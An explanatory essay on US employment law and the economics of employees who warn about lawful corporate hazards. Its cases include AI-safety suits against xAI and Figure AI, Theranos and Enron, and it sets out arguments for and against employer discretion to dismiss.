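# Employees as a source of warnings about corporate hazards, and the case for employer discretion

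## Dismissal at will and the worker who warns of a lawful danger

In the United States, a private employer may usually dismiss a worker for warning about a lawful hazard, meaning a product or practice of the firm that endangers people outside it but violates no existing law or rule. Employment there is at will by default, which means that either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. Courts and legislatures have made many exceptions. Some protect people who report wrongdoing at work, but most of these cover only reports of illegal conduct. Legal scholars, and more recently people who work on artificial intelligence (AI), disagree about whether the law should protect warnings about lawful hazards too.

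Devin Kim, a software engineer, is suing xAI and its parent SpaceX over his dismissal. He joined xAI, which Elon Musk founded to develop the chatbot Grok, in April 2024. In the complaint his lawyers filed in a California court, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim v. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), Kim says he told managers from December 2024 onward that the company was neglecting safety. He feared that Grok could give users workable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons, and he proposed stricter tests and training the model to refuse such questions. He also reported that Grok treated racial groups differently. Kim says the co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him on September 15, 2025, the week Kim planned to present this work to the company's leaders. These are Kim's allegations, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according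 to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

Much of what Kim describes is a worry about what a powerful chatbot might do to the public, whether or not a statute covers it. But California's general whistleblower statute protects only reports of suspected violations of law, so the lawyers have tied the weapons warnings to a federal weapons statute, the findings on race to a section of California's Government Code about AI, and the doubts about Grok's reliability to consumer-protection law. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, relies on the same whistleblower statute. He says that Figure fired him days after he warned executives about its humanoid robots (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

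Courts may find that some of these laws did apply. But suppose a second engineer has the same fear about a similar product and can't point to any law against releasing it. The engineer tells a manager, who disagrees, and the company fires the engineer. In most states this engineer has no good legal claim.

### The at-will rule

Forty-nine states follow the at-will rule, as Shawn Ali (2026) sets out in *Filling in the Gap*, a note in the *Georgetown Law Journal*. The exception is Montana, which passed a law against wrongful discharge in 1987. Even there, an employer needs only "good cause" to dismiss a worker, which the statute defines to include disruption of the employer's operation, so a company could still try to argue that a persistent critic had disrupted its work.

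Collective bargaining agreements commonly replace the at-will default with a rule that allows dismissal only for just cause, which the employer must show. But such agreements covered only about 6% of private-sector workers in 2022, according to *Was it something I said?*, a survey of the law on employee speech by the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-oriented think tank.

The default also weakens the exceptions to it. An employer who may dismiss for no reason need not explain itself, so a worker who suspects an unlawful reason has to find it and prove it. Cynthia Estlund, a labor law scholar at New York University, points out in an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prof. Cynthia Estlund (NYU) in the Journal of Free Speech Law* that the employer controls nearly all the relevant documents and employs most of the witnesses. In Gruendel's case, Figure's stated reason for the dismissal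 was a "change in direction", according to an account of the suit by the law firm DDG. Gruendel must persuade a court that the real reason was his safety warnings, and he relies heavily on how soon the dismissal followed them.

### The public policy exception

Judges in most states have created a public policy exception to at-will employment, which lets workers sue if they are dismissed for an act that established public policy protects. Most of these states sort the protected acts into four kinds: refusing to commit an unlawful act, performing an important public obligation, exercising a statutory right, and whistleblowing.

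Although whistleblowing is on the list, the second engineer must first show that a clear public policy exists and that the dismissal violates it. Some courts accept only policies the legislature has enacted, while others also consider federal regulations, earlier court decisions and codes of professional ethics. No statute forbids a lawful hazard, so a stricter court will probably find no policy to enforce. Ali points out that this strict approach makes the exception largely redundant. If a statute did forbid the company's conduct, the worker could usually sue under the state's whistleblower statute and would have little need of a judge-made exception.

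Courts read public policy narrowly for two reasons. They are wary of legislating from the bench, since a judge who could find public policy anywhere could abolish at-will employment case by case. They must also weigh the worker's interest in the job and the public's interest in its laws against the employer's interest in running the business, with little guidance on how much weight to give each. Narrow readings can have severe results. In 2023 West Virginia's highest court rejected the claim of a cable technician who had reported coworkers for sabotaging communication lines, which is a crime in that state. The court classed the statute as one about property and found no substantial public policy in it that could support the suit.

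A small minority of states use a more flexible test. The worker must show that a clear public policy exists, that discouraging the worker's conduct would jeopardize it, and that the conduct caused the dismissal. The employer must also lack an overriding justification. In Ohio, one of these states, the test helped two dental workers who had warned their employer about a dentist who came to work hungover and had injured a patient. Their claim under the state whistleblower statute failed because the dentist's behavior, as they reported it, was not criminal, but the employer tried and failed to end their public policy claim before trial. West Virginia also uses the flexible test, yet the cable technician lost there. Judges' willingness to call a policy clear seems to matter more than which test they apply.

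The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the common law, took a fairly broad view in its 2015 *Restatement of Employment Law*. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the *Restatement* would protect workers who report conduct that they reasonably and in good faith believe violates a law or an established principle of a professional code that protects the public. It would also protect other acts that directly further a well-established public policy. Courts are free to adopt or ignore this view. Where they adopt it, an engineer whose profession has a recognized code on public safety could cite that code even when no law applied. A machine-learning researcher might have more trouble finding a code that a court would accept.

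Kim's suit includes a claim of this type. Besides the whistleblower statute, the lawyers cite a passage in California's Government Code declaring that AI systems should not discriminate and that generative AI needs guardrails against risks such as bioterrorism. If the claim goes forward, the court may have to decide whether such a general declaration is clear enough to limit an employer's power to dismiss.

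### Anti-retaliation statutes

Legislatures have also passed anti-retaliation statutes, which forbid employers to punish workers for particular kinds of report. Most of the many federal statutes cover a narrow range of lawbreaking. The broadest, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, covers only public-sector employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects private-sector workers who complain about unsafe workplace practices, but its main purpose is to keep workers safe, which leaves out an engineer who thinks a product will injure customers or strangers.

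State statutes reach more people, though some, like Georgia's, apply only to public employees. Nearly all require the worker to report something illegal or something he or she reasonably believes to be illegal. The reasonable-belief standard, which California's statute uses, protects a worker who had reasonable grounds for a warning, even if it proves mistaken. But it does nothing for a worker who correctly warns of a danger that no law prohibits.

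In Minnesota, a worker may be mistaken about what happened, but the reported conduct must be something that would violate an actual law if it did happen, the employment law firm Littler explains in its account of a state supreme court ruling. An earlier Minnesota case involved a worker much like the second engineer, except that he believed the law was on his side. Michael Obst managed quality assurance at a maker of windshield-wiper controls. When a testing machine broke down, he objected that the company was departing from the test plan it had agreed with Ford and had not told Ford. The company later dismissed him. A jury found that it had retaliated, but the state supreme court ruled for the company. In *Obst v. Microtron, Inc*, Justice Page (2000) reasoned that Obst's reports concerned the company's obligations to Ford, not the federal duty to notify the government of safety defects. The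 ruling also depended on whether Obst had spoken in order to expose an illegality. That part is no longer a safe guide because the legislature redefined good faith in 2013. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2017) noted that a later decision on the new definition could lead to more lawsuits by employees.

A few states protect workers who warn of a danger even if it is lawful. New York protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's activity, policy or practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Maine protects good-faith reports of any condition or practice that would put someone's health or safety at risk. A Colorado statute may do something similar, though its text concerns workplace dangers and the state's highest court has not yet interpreted it. Some exceptions cover only particular industries. California, for example, lets health care workers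 report concerns about patient safety without alleging that anyone broke the law. Leaving aside recent statutes and bills written for AI companies, a worker who warns about a lawful but dangerous chatbot might therefore be protected in New York but not in California.

### Warning inside, warning outside and refusing

The second engineer told a manager. The engineer had other options, and both the law and the arguments about it treat them differently.

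An internal disclosure is a warning given within the firm, for instance to a supervisor, a safety team or the board. Kim, Gruendel and Obst all describe such warnings. The firm learns of the concern and still decides what to do about it. An external disclosure goes to a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public, and it may include confidential information. The firm then no longer controls who acts on the warning. In a refusal, the worker declines to do a task, such as releasing the product or training the next version. The worker need not disclose anything, but the firm has to find someone else to do the task or stop.

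The law treats these acts differently in ways that a worker could hardly guess. Texas courts apply the public policy exception only to workers fired for refusing to commit an unlawful act, which excludes those fired for reporting one. Some state whistleblower statutes require the worker to report to a supervisor first, and others to the government first, so a worker who picks the wrong recipient can lose protection for an otherwise valid report. New York's statute covers disclosures to a supervisor or a public body. The *Restatement* lists refusing and reporting separately, and it covers refusal to commit acts that the worker reasonably believes violate a law or other well-established public policy.

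Ali's own proposal depends on the distinction. Ali would have courts protect any worker who raises a reasonable concern about public health or safety with a supervisor, even if the reported conduct was legal, if the report caused the dismissal and the employer has no overriding justification. The second engineer would pass the first part of this test, but an engineer who had taken the same concern straight to a newspaper would fail it.

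The National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on organizing at work, also may not protect workers who go public about a product. It covers private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together to improve their working conditions. One engineer's warning about danger to the public will usually meet neither condition, because it comes from one person and concerns other people's safety. Workers who act as a group may also go unprotected. When workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise put up posters linking their lack of paid sick leave to the risk that customers would eat food made by sick staff, a federal appeals court held that they had disparaged the product disloyally and had lost the Act's protection. The Economic Policy Institute objects that this rule discourages workers from showing customers how working conditions affect them.

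### Public employees and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects free speech only against the government. A private company therefore does not violate the Constitution when it fires someone for speaking, although a city or a federal agency may violate it by doing the same.

Public employees have a qualified right to free speech. When they speak as citizens on a matter of public concern, courts weigh their interest in speaking against the government's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently. Andrew Strom, a lawyer for a performers' union, gives the example of Ardith McPherson, a clerical worker at a Texas law enforcement agency. On the day a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, McPherson told a coworker that she hoped a second attempt would succeed. The agency fired her, but the Supreme Court ruled in her favor because the remark had not endangered the office's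 work. Strom sees no compelling reason for public employees to have more of this freedom than private employees.

That argument supports changing the law, but it gives the second engineer no grounds to sue. Public-employee cases have a more limited use, as a source of rules that a legislature could borrow for private firms. Judges in those cases have had to decide what makes speech valuable to the public and how much trouble it must cause before an employer may punish it. Connecticut has borrowed from them in a statute that extends First Amendment protection to private-sector workers, unless the speech substantially or materially interferes with the employee's job performance or working relationship with the employer. It is still unclear what counts as public concern under the statute. Connecticut's supreme court rejected the claim of a worker who said that his employer had fired him for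 objecting to an order to display American flags at work stations.

### The two positions

Advocates of more protection argue that the power to dismiss suppresses information the public needs. Workers who expect to lose their jobs for giving a warning will often keep quiet, leaving people outside the firm exposed to a danger they know nothing about. Economists call this a third-party effect, meaning a harm or benefit to people outside the employment contract. Advocates also argue that a hazard's lawfulness is a poor reason to leave the warning unprotected, since the hazard may be lawful only because legislators have not heard of it yet.

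Defenders of the present rule start from the employer-autonomy rationale, which holds that a firm should decide what risks to run and whom to employ, within limits set by legislatures. They argue that a worker who thinks those limits too loose is free to quit and to campaign for stricter ones. The legal scholar Richard Epstein made the best-known modern case for the at-will contract in 1984, partly by arguing that each side's freedom to end the contract balances the other's. Ali replies that equal freedom to end the contract does not make it fair, because many workers cannot afford to lose a paycheck.

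Defenders of employer discretion raise three objections to protecting warnings about lawful hazards. First, protected critics would interfere with the firm's work and with managers' ability to direct it. Second, the law would reward disloyalty to an employer that has done nothing illegal. Third, reasonable people disagree about how dangerous a new product is, and protection might put one employee's estimate in place of the firm's. The force of each objection depends partly on what the worker did. A memo to a supervisor is hard to describe as disloyal, even if the supervisor thinks it alarmist, while a leak to a journalist is open to all three objections.

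## What employees know that directors, regulators and investors do not

The case for protecting an engineer who warns of a lawful hazard starts with what the engineer knows that others don't. Every large firm has monitors, people who are in a position to detect its misconduct or hazards, such as directors, auditors, regulators, outside evaluators and employees. If the other monitors could see a hazard as clearly as the engineer does, the public would lose little when the firm dismissed the engineer. Several legal scholars argue that they usually can't. But these scholars write mostly about fraud and other lawbreaking, and parts of their argument are weaker when the hazard is legal.

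### How bad news gets lost

Richard Moberly (2006), in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Structural Model to Encourage Corporate Whistleblowers*, starts from a shared weakness of a company's traditional monitors, who depend on its executives to tell them what happens inside. Directors watch the managers on behalf of shareholders, auditors and outside lawyers check accounts and transactions, and government agencies send inspectors and demand regular reports. They all depend on executives because they stand outside the company's daily work, which also helps to keep them independent.

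Executives can lie to directors, but often they don't need to, because subordinates hold back bad news or soften it as it travels upward. Moberly draws on earlier research to explain why. Subordinates feel loyal to senior managers rather than to the board, worry about their careers, and assume that directors want only hard numbers, such as costs and expected returns. Some also suspect that directors would rather not hear about ugly facts officially. Outside directors, who may meet only a few times a year, have little chance to notice what is missing.

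Moberly's main example is Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after years of accounting fraud. Employees complained repeatedly to executives about the entities Enron used to keep debt off its books. Those complaints never reached the board, which waived the company's code of ethics three times to approve the conflicts of interest that the entities created. Sherron Watkins, the best-known Enron whistleblower, described her concerns in a letter to the chief executive, Kenneth Lay. Lay asked a law firm to investigate, but the firm had approved many of the transactions that worried Watkins. One of its lawyers then assured the directors there was no problem, and none of them asked to see her letter.

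At the telecommunications company WorldCom, by contrast, the head of internal auditing, Cynthia Cooper, went directly to the board, which disclosed the false accounting she reported and fired the chief financial officer. Moberly concludes that employees' knowledge helps only if it reaches someone with the authority to act. He therefore favors a part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after these scandals, that requires public companies to give employees a direct channel to independent directors. The channel is for complaints about accounting and auditing, so the Act does not guarantee a similar route for an engineer worried about a product.

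News of physical danger can also fail to reach directors. *Whistleblowers*, by Deborah DeMott, discusses a lawsuit against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose product caused a listeria outbreak and three deaths. According to the complaint, managers had heard about quality problems but told the board nothing until the company issued its first recalls. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go forward. It held that nominal compliance with food-safety regulations did not show that the board had a system for monitoring safety.

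Investors also face the cost of finding information. Employees pick up much of what they know as a by-product of their work, as DeMott explains, drawing on research by three economists. A short-seller, who profits if a company's share price falls, has a strong motive to look for hidden trouble but must pay to find it and put up capital to bet on it. If a hazard harms outsiders without ever affecting the share price, even a short-seller has no financial reason to look for it.

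Despite all this, the usual academic models of corporate governance leave out employees who raise alarms. DeMott finds that they are also missing from the formal structures based on a company's charter and bylaws. She wants the law to make boards responsible for whistleblowing policies, as New York already does for larger nonprofits. A credible report creates what she calls friction, because senior people have to defend a story they would otherwise take for granted.

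Technology companies add deliberate secrecy to these ordinary failures. In *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, Hannah Bloch-Wehba (2024) argues that they have nearly complete control over information about themselves, and that lawmakers, regulators and the public have come to rely on leaks for crucial facts. *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* (2023), a shorter version of her argument, describes how the firms claim trade secrecy and make workers sign broad nondisclosure agreements. Some track workers' keystrokes or stop them from seeing colleagues' calendar entries. Many publish transparency reports, but they choose what goes into them. Outsiders learned how Facebook was struggling with the harms its product caused only after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed tens of thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021.

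### Engineers as regulators

Rory Van Loo (2026) makes a broader claim than Moberly in *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, arguing that private employees are already part of the regulatory system because government agencies have spent decades giving them regulatory work. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires company lawyers to report securities violations to their superiors and, if the chief legal officer responds badly, to the board. The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion privacy settlement with Facebook required the company's staff to monitor its compliance, report violations and police other firms that used its data. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Environmental Protection Agency's settlement with BP required a hotline for employees' concerns. Without company staff, government inspectors would have to do this work, or it would not be done.

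Lawyers, human resources staff and compliance officers do most of the monitoring inside companies. The United States had about 384,000 compliance officers in 2023, up from 273,000 in 2016. Van Loo thinks that regulators rely too much on these groups and too little on core employees, such as engineers and scientists, who do the firm's main work. Core employees understand the technology because they build it. They may also be cheaper as monitors, since they develop the company's products at the same time.

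Agencies have trouble hiring people with the same expertise because they pay less than industry does, and companies keep trade secrets that even a gifted regulator would need to see. Industry's work has also become harder for outsiders to follow. Oil companies drill miles deeper than they did twenty years ago, and industry introduces about 700 new chemicals a year. Van Loo compares the FTC, which has just over 1,000 employees and fewer than 50 computer engineers, with Meta, which has more than 70,000 employees, most of them with engineering or other technical skills. The FTC must also oversee many other technology companies and industries as different as pharmaceuticals and oil.

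Given these numbers, the FTC seems unlikely ever to match Meta's expertise. But they don't show how many people at Meta know about a particular hazard, which could be a few dozen or only two. If only two people know, the public depends heavily on what happens when one of them speaks up. The same may be true of an AI company, where only a few engineers might know which safety tests the company decided to skip.

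Employees must also be willing to report what they know. Van Loo cites a business ethics survey in which 86% of employees who had seen misconduct in 2020 said they reported it. Moberly cites a review of six older studies in which the average reporting rate was only 42%. The studies may have counted different things, and some people may say in a survey that they reported misconduct when they didn't. Van Loo adds that employees overwhelmingly report problems internally, which leaves the people who caused a problem well placed to bury it.

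Van Loo answers that the possibility of an outside report gives employees more influence inside the company. The more likely an engineer seems to go to a regulator, the more weight an executive must give the engineer's objection, even if the engineer never reports it. In support, he cites a study of the SEC's whistleblower program, which pays for tips and keeps their sources confidential. Fraud became less likely after the program began, apparently because companies with poor compliance systems improved their hotlines and appointed directors who were better at auditing. But the program covers securities violations and offers large rewards, so it is uncertain whether simply banning retaliation for warnings about lawful hazards would have a similar effect.

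Companies can also limit what regulators and employees learn. Managers often choose which employees an inspector meets. Van Loo gives the example of factories that made well-known food brands and put migrant children on the night shift because inspectors came during the day. Managers might also tell their own staff less. Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024) study this possibility in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*. In their mathematical model, a manager knows how good a project is and can divert cash from it for private benefit. The manager describes the project to an employee, who may leak the description. In the model, stronger incentives for whistleblowers make leaks more informative and reduce misconduct, but they can also lower the firm's value because the manager distorts the description.

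The model probably fits a finance department better than a laboratory. In the model, the employee learns about the project from the manager, but an engineer who runs a test sees the result before the manager does. A firm that feared leaks could still limit what each engineer knows by dividing the testing among more teams or restricting access to the results.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Silicon Valley company that sold blood tests, shows how much laboratory staff can know that others don't. Tyler Shultz took his first job there after graduating from Stanford. He later described the company as split between a "carpeted world" of executives, directors and marketing staff and a "tiled world" of laboratories, where workers struggled with faulty Theranos machines. Shultz reported the problems to a New York State regulator, under a false name, and to his grandfather, a Theranos director. He also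 sent the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, a long account of discrepancies in the tests. The chief operating officer sent a hostile reply, and Shultz resigned. He later spoke at length to a reporter from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Another employee, Erika Cheung, reported Theranos to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that inspected its laboratories. The agency's inspectors had visited before without finding the problem. After Cheung's tip they returned unannounced, and the agency shut the laboratory down. Van Loo thinks the regulatory system did catch Theranos, through its backup plan of employee tips, and that critics who blamed the agency for missing the problem overlook this. Nobody would have needed to go outside the company if Holmes had listened to the scientists who first raised concerns internally.

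DeMott gives more of the credit to the newspaper. She thinks the *Journal*'s reporting most likely doomed Theranos, partly by putting pressure on the federal agency to act. The reporter's first lead came from a pathologist outside the company who thought its claims sounded too good to be true. But the reporter needed Shultz and other insiders to confirm the story before he could persuade his editors to publish it.

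Shultz warned his grandfather, a Theranos director, about the problem. His grandfather had good reason to listen to him, but the warning did not stop the company. This complicates the argument that directors fail mainly because nobody tells them what is going wrong. Shultz and Cheung could also report lawbreaking, because Theranos was deceiving its customers and investors, but their evidence about the machines would have been just as useful to patients if no law had applied.

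### The same argument about public employees

The Supreme Court has used similar reasoning to explain why the First Amendment gives public employees some protection. *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) concerned a teacher who wrote to a newspaper criticizing how the school board handled money. Heidi Kitrosser's *The Special Value of Public Employee Speech* (2015) identifies two reasons for protection in *Pickering* and later cases. One is that people should not lose their free-speech rights as citizens by taking a government job. The other, which Kitrosser calls special value, is that public employees are likely to have informed opinions about how their employers operate, and the public benefits from hearing them.

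Congress gave much the same reason when it reformed the civil service in 1978. According to a Senate report quoted by the Congressional Research Service (1998), "Whenever misdeeds take place in a Federal agency, there are employees who know".

The Court returned to the point in *Waters v. Churchill* (1994). Cheryl Churchill, an obstetrics nurse at a public hospital in Illinois, had lost her job for criticizing her employer. The Court observed that people who work for an agency are frequently "in the best position to know what ails" it (opinion reproduced by Leagle). Churchill's freedom to criticize still had limits. *The Costs of Agencies*, by Kermit Roosevelt, explains that the Court judged the dismissal by what administrators could reasonably have believed she said, and considered that such remarks might discourage a colleague from working in the department.

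*Lane v. Franks* (2014) concerned the director of a statewide youth program who had testified under oath about financial fraud in the program. A lower court had ruled that his employer could punish him for testifying because he had learned the facts through his job. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning, saying that public employees' speech about subjects related to their jobs has special value precisely because they "gain knowledge of matters of public concern through their employment".

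Kitrosser argues that this conflicts with a rule the Court adopted eight years earlier in *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, which denies First Amendment protection to anything employees say as part of their job. The rule doesn't protect an auditor who reports a false account to a supervisor, because reporting it is part of the job, even though the auditor's speech is especially valuable. A legislature that borrowed from the public-employee cases for private firms would have to decide whether to include this rule, which would leave many of the people best placed to notice a hazard unprotected. Gruendel's job in product safety and Obst's in quality assurance, for example, arguably included warning about defects.

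The argument from special value applies to public and private employers alike, since a nurse in a private hospital can learn as much about its failings as Churchill learned about those of her public one. But the public has a stronger claim to information about public hospitals, because citizens fund them and elect the officials who oversee them. A private company owes the public no general account of how it works, so advocates of protecting its employees have to point to an effect on third parties, such as that of an unreliable blood test or contaminated ice cream.

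### What one employee can and cannot see

In 2007 Moberly told a congressional committee that employees are on the ground inside a corporation and, "collectively", know everything about its inner workings (testimony posted by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats). "Collectively" matters here because no single employee knows everything, and many know nothing about a particular problem. Moberly accepts that many employees of the companies in the scandals had no reason to suspect anything.

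A large firm may therefore receive many accurate reports and still miss the problem. DeMott gives the example of Wells Fargo, whose staff opened millions of accounts in customers' names without permission, even though the bank appeared to have a strong compliance program. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Veronica Root Martinez, DeMott explains that large organizations tend to investigate reports one at a time, within separate divisions, without putting them together. At Wells Fargo, nobody noticed a pattern across divisions that pointed to bad incentives and weak controls. An employee who reported one false account would have been right about it but probably would not have known how widespread the practice was.

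Junior employees may also lack context. An engineer who sees a product fail a test may not know that another team has already fixed the fault, or that the company has decided to sell the product only for uses in which the fault is harmless. DeMott acknowledges that whistleblowers can be mistaken or have mixed motives. She suggests that senior managers might be better sources, but they are more likely to have taken part in any wrongdoing and so have more to lose by reporting it.

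The law also affects which facts come out. Bloch-Wehba warns that if a statute protects people who report financial fraud but not those who report data breaches, the public will probably hear more about fraud than about breaches. Technology workers have adapted by taking their concerns to the SEC and arguing that their company misled investors about its risks, much as Kim's lawyers tied his safety warnings to whatever laws they could find. Hazards that are legal and can't be presented as a lie to investors are among the least likely to come out. Speaking up is also harder on workers without savings, who are less able to afford losing a job or fighting a lawsuit.

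Bloch-Wehba also warns that legislators may come to wait for alarms instead of inspecting an industry regularly. They may then write laws about the latest scandal and neglect problems that no insider has exposed. Bloch-Wehba still wants employee warnings alongside mandatory disclosure, partly because regulators may need insiders to check whether what a company discloses is true.

Evidence that employees make good monitors is limited. Van Loo says there is too little data on whether compliance systems work to settle the criticisms of them. He cites a study that found corporate crime rising since the 2008 financial crisis, while compliance departments grew quickly, and takes this as indirect support for the critics. The support is weak because crime might have risen even faster without those departments. Even if the departments had failed, that would not show that engineers could do better,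 which Van Loo offers as a hypothesis for others to test. He also leaves aside most of the costs and benefits of employees pressing a company to do more than the law requires, as those who warn of lawful hazards usually do.

The law already prohibits false accounting entries, so an accountant who finds one does not have to decide whether it is acceptable. An engineer who finds a lawful hazard has no such standard to apply. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in three of every hundred trials. The engineer who ran the trials knows that number better than any director or regulator could. Whether it is too high depends on factors such as how easily people could find the instructions elsewhere, what other safeguards the company has and the consequences of a delay. The engineer may know less about these than a manager does, or may weigh them differently.

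Employees have a greater advantage in knowing the facts than in judging how much those facts matter. The two are hard to separate completely, because a regulator with fewer than 50 engineers may need the person who ran the trials to explain what the result means. Still, directors and regulators can check a report that sets out the tests and their results, whereas they have to trust the employee's judgment if the report says only that the product is too dangerous to release.

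Moberly worries that a channel to the board could bring in so many complaints that directors would have no time to deal with them properly or to oversee the business. He suggests letting ethics officers or outside firms review complaints first, as long as they answer to the board and not to the executives.

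## How the power to dismiss can suppress warnings the public needs

An engineer who reports a hazard may lose their job, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Estlund's *Free Speech and Due Process in the Workplace* (1995) describes such warnings as a public good in the economist's sense. The worker can't keep the benefits of the information, and usually can't share the burdens with the people it helps, such as the effort of finding out what the employer is doing and the risk of retaliation. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, and Estlund argues that legal protection can encourage workers to supply more.

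### What the employment contract leaves out

An employer and a worker can bargain over anything that affects the two of them. A worker who cares a lot about job security, for example, can accept lower pay in return for it. But the people a product might injure take no part in the bargain, so neither side has much reason to consider what a warning would be worth to those people, and the wage doesn't reflect that value.

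Stewart Schwab, a law professor at Cornell, argued in 1996 that courts tend to apply the public policy exception to at-will employment when a dismissal clearly affects people outside the contract, according to *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2002). The case that lawyers usually treat as the exception's origin fits this argument. In Ali's account, the Teamsters union ordered an employee to lie to a committee of the California legislature and fired him when he refused. A state appeals court held in 1959 that this violated public policy. The union and the employee might both have accepted a contract that paid him to lie, but the legislature and the public would have been harmed.

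The National Cash Register Company, by contrast, fired a salesman just before his commission on a large sale was due. A Massachusetts court ruled for him under a different and less common exception, which requires the employer to act in good faith. Only he bore the loss, and he could in principle have asked for a contract that protected him against it.

Schwab's reasoning would seem to cover lawful hazards too, since an injury hurts a stranger just as much when no statute forbids its cause. But courts read public policy too narrowly to extend the reasoning that far. A judge can look up a statute more easily than estimate the size of an effect on third parties.

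Not everyone accepts that these effects are large. A 1995 Cato Institute article on employment at will argues, like Epstein, that the contract suits both sides, and adds that critics had never documented third-party effects substantial enough to justify interference. This was a fair challenge at the time, but *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) has since linked the public policy exception to fewer workplace injuries. Silence is also hard to document, because outsiders rarely learn when an employee withholds a warning.

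### An engineer who stays silent

An invented example shows how far the worker's interest can differ from the public's. An engineer learns that a product has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm to people outside the firm, so the expected harm is $5 million. If the engineer warns a manager, the firm will take precautions that halve the risk. The warning is therefore worth $2.5 million to outsiders.

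Speaking up also carries a 40% chance of dismissal, which would cost the engineer $300,000 in lost pay and damaged prospects, so the expected cost is $120,000. The engineer would give up only $5,000 for the satisfaction of having spoken, and so says nothing. Outsiders would gain by paying the engineer $120,000 for the warning, which is worth about twenty times as much to them, but they make no offer because they don't know the engineer has a warning to give.

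Suppose a new law forbids retaliation. The firm becomes more careful, and the chance of dismissal falls to 10%. If the firm fires the engineer anyway, a lawsuit recovers half the loss, leaving $150,000. The expected cost of speaking falls to $15,000, an eighth of what it was, but this is still three times what a clear conscience is worth to the engineer, so the engineer stays silent. To change that decision, the law would have to push the chance of dismissal below about 3% or let the engineer recover more than five-sixths of the loss.

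Assuming the engineer recovers half may be generous. Estlund cites a RAND Corporation study in which most wrongful-discharge suits yielded about half a year's salary. At that rate, the engineer would need to earn $300,000 a year to recover $150,000.

Legal protection would still persuade some people to speak. An engineer willing to lose up to $50,000 to give a warning would stay silent without the law and speak with it, and so would anyone else whose limit was between $15,000 and $120,000. If fifty people know about the hazard, there is a good chance that at least one falls in this range, but if only two know, perhaps neither does.

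Real workers don't calculate so exactly. Many also think they have more protection from arbitrary dismissal than they do, according to research that Ali cites, which could make them more willing to speak up than the example predicts. Estlund relies mainly on the assumption that workers respond sensibly to the risks of speaking up, and she acknowledges that the evidence is incomplete. In 1991 several leading researchers wrote that no study of whistleblowing had yet confirmed that fear of retaliation deters it. A later study found that employees believed such fear did deter whistleblowing.

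The most detailed survey she discusses covered more than 13,000 federal employees in 1992. Of these, 18% had seen illegal or wasteful activity, and about half of them had reported it to someone who might be able to act. Among those who had not, 33% said they feared retaliation, but 59% thought nothing would be done.

As that second answer shows, the invented example leaves out the possibility that the firm will ignore the warning, which a ban on retaliation would not prevent. If the chance of the firm acting were only one in four, the warning would be worth $625,000 to outsiders, while the engineer would run the same risk of dismissal as before.

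### Why a lawful hazard is the hardest case

A firm's interest in a warning depends partly on who will pay for the harm. If the firm in the example expected to compensate everyone for the full $50 million, the warning would save it $2.5 million, and it would have good reason to welcome the engineer's warning. If it expected to pay only a tenth of the harm, the warning would save it $250,000. If the precautions would also delay the product at a cost of $1 million, the firm would be better off ignoring the warning, even though outsiders would gain far more from the delay than the firm would lose.

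Firms are more likely to be in this position when the hazard is lawful, because they face no fine for it, though they may still be sued. Understaffing a hospital ward is not usually illegal in itself, for instance, but Ali notes that patients can typically sue over negligence that results from it. Such suits do less to change a firm's behavior if victims can't trace the harm to one company, or if the harm would exceed the company's assets.

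After a patient attempted suicide, managers at a Georgia hospital asked the staff on duty for statements so that they could learn what had gone wrong with their procedures. One of them, a psychiatric nurse named Catherine Coward, told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible. In Ali's account, the hospital fired her for saying so. A Georgia court rejected her claim under the state's whistleblower statute because no state law made understaffing a crime. Colleagues who saw what happened to her would probably be more careful when managers asked them for statements.

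Speaking up would still carry other risks even if the law fully protected the worker's job. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, pointed out in *Beyond Protection* (2007) that people who expose securities fraud may face blacklisting by other employers, ostracism by coworkers and years of psychological strain. Some have signed contracts that discourage disclosure. Others know that exposing a huge fraud could destroy the company they work for.

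Rapp therefore wants to pay whistleblowers as well as protect them. His model is the False Claims Act, under which people who expose fraud against the federal government can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers. A reward of just over $10,000 would be enough to persuade the protected engineer in the example. But Rapp's rewards would come from money recovered in fraud lawsuits. A lawful hazard may produce no such recovery, especially if the warning succeeds and nobody gets hurt. To reward these warnings, a legislature would have to find the money elsewhere and decide which ones deserved it.

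### When firms want to hear bad news

Firms also have their own reasons to listen, which may make legal protection less necessary. A fault that managers hear about early is often cheaper to fix. Firing the person who found it can hurt morale, drive away other workers, and make it harder to recruit good ones. Estlund accepts that these effects restrain employers. A company competing for a few skilled engineers might protect its critics even if no law required it.

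She thinks these restraints are weaker than people often suppose. Reputation restrains a firm only if applicants know how it treats its critics, and they usually know little about this. Firms with high turnover have less to lose from low morale, since they don't expect much loyalty. And the warnings most useful to the public may also do the firm the most harm, because they bring outside scrutiny or threaten a profitable way of doing business. Firing one critic removes a source of trouble and teaches others to keep quiet, which may be worth more to the firm than the goodwill it loses.

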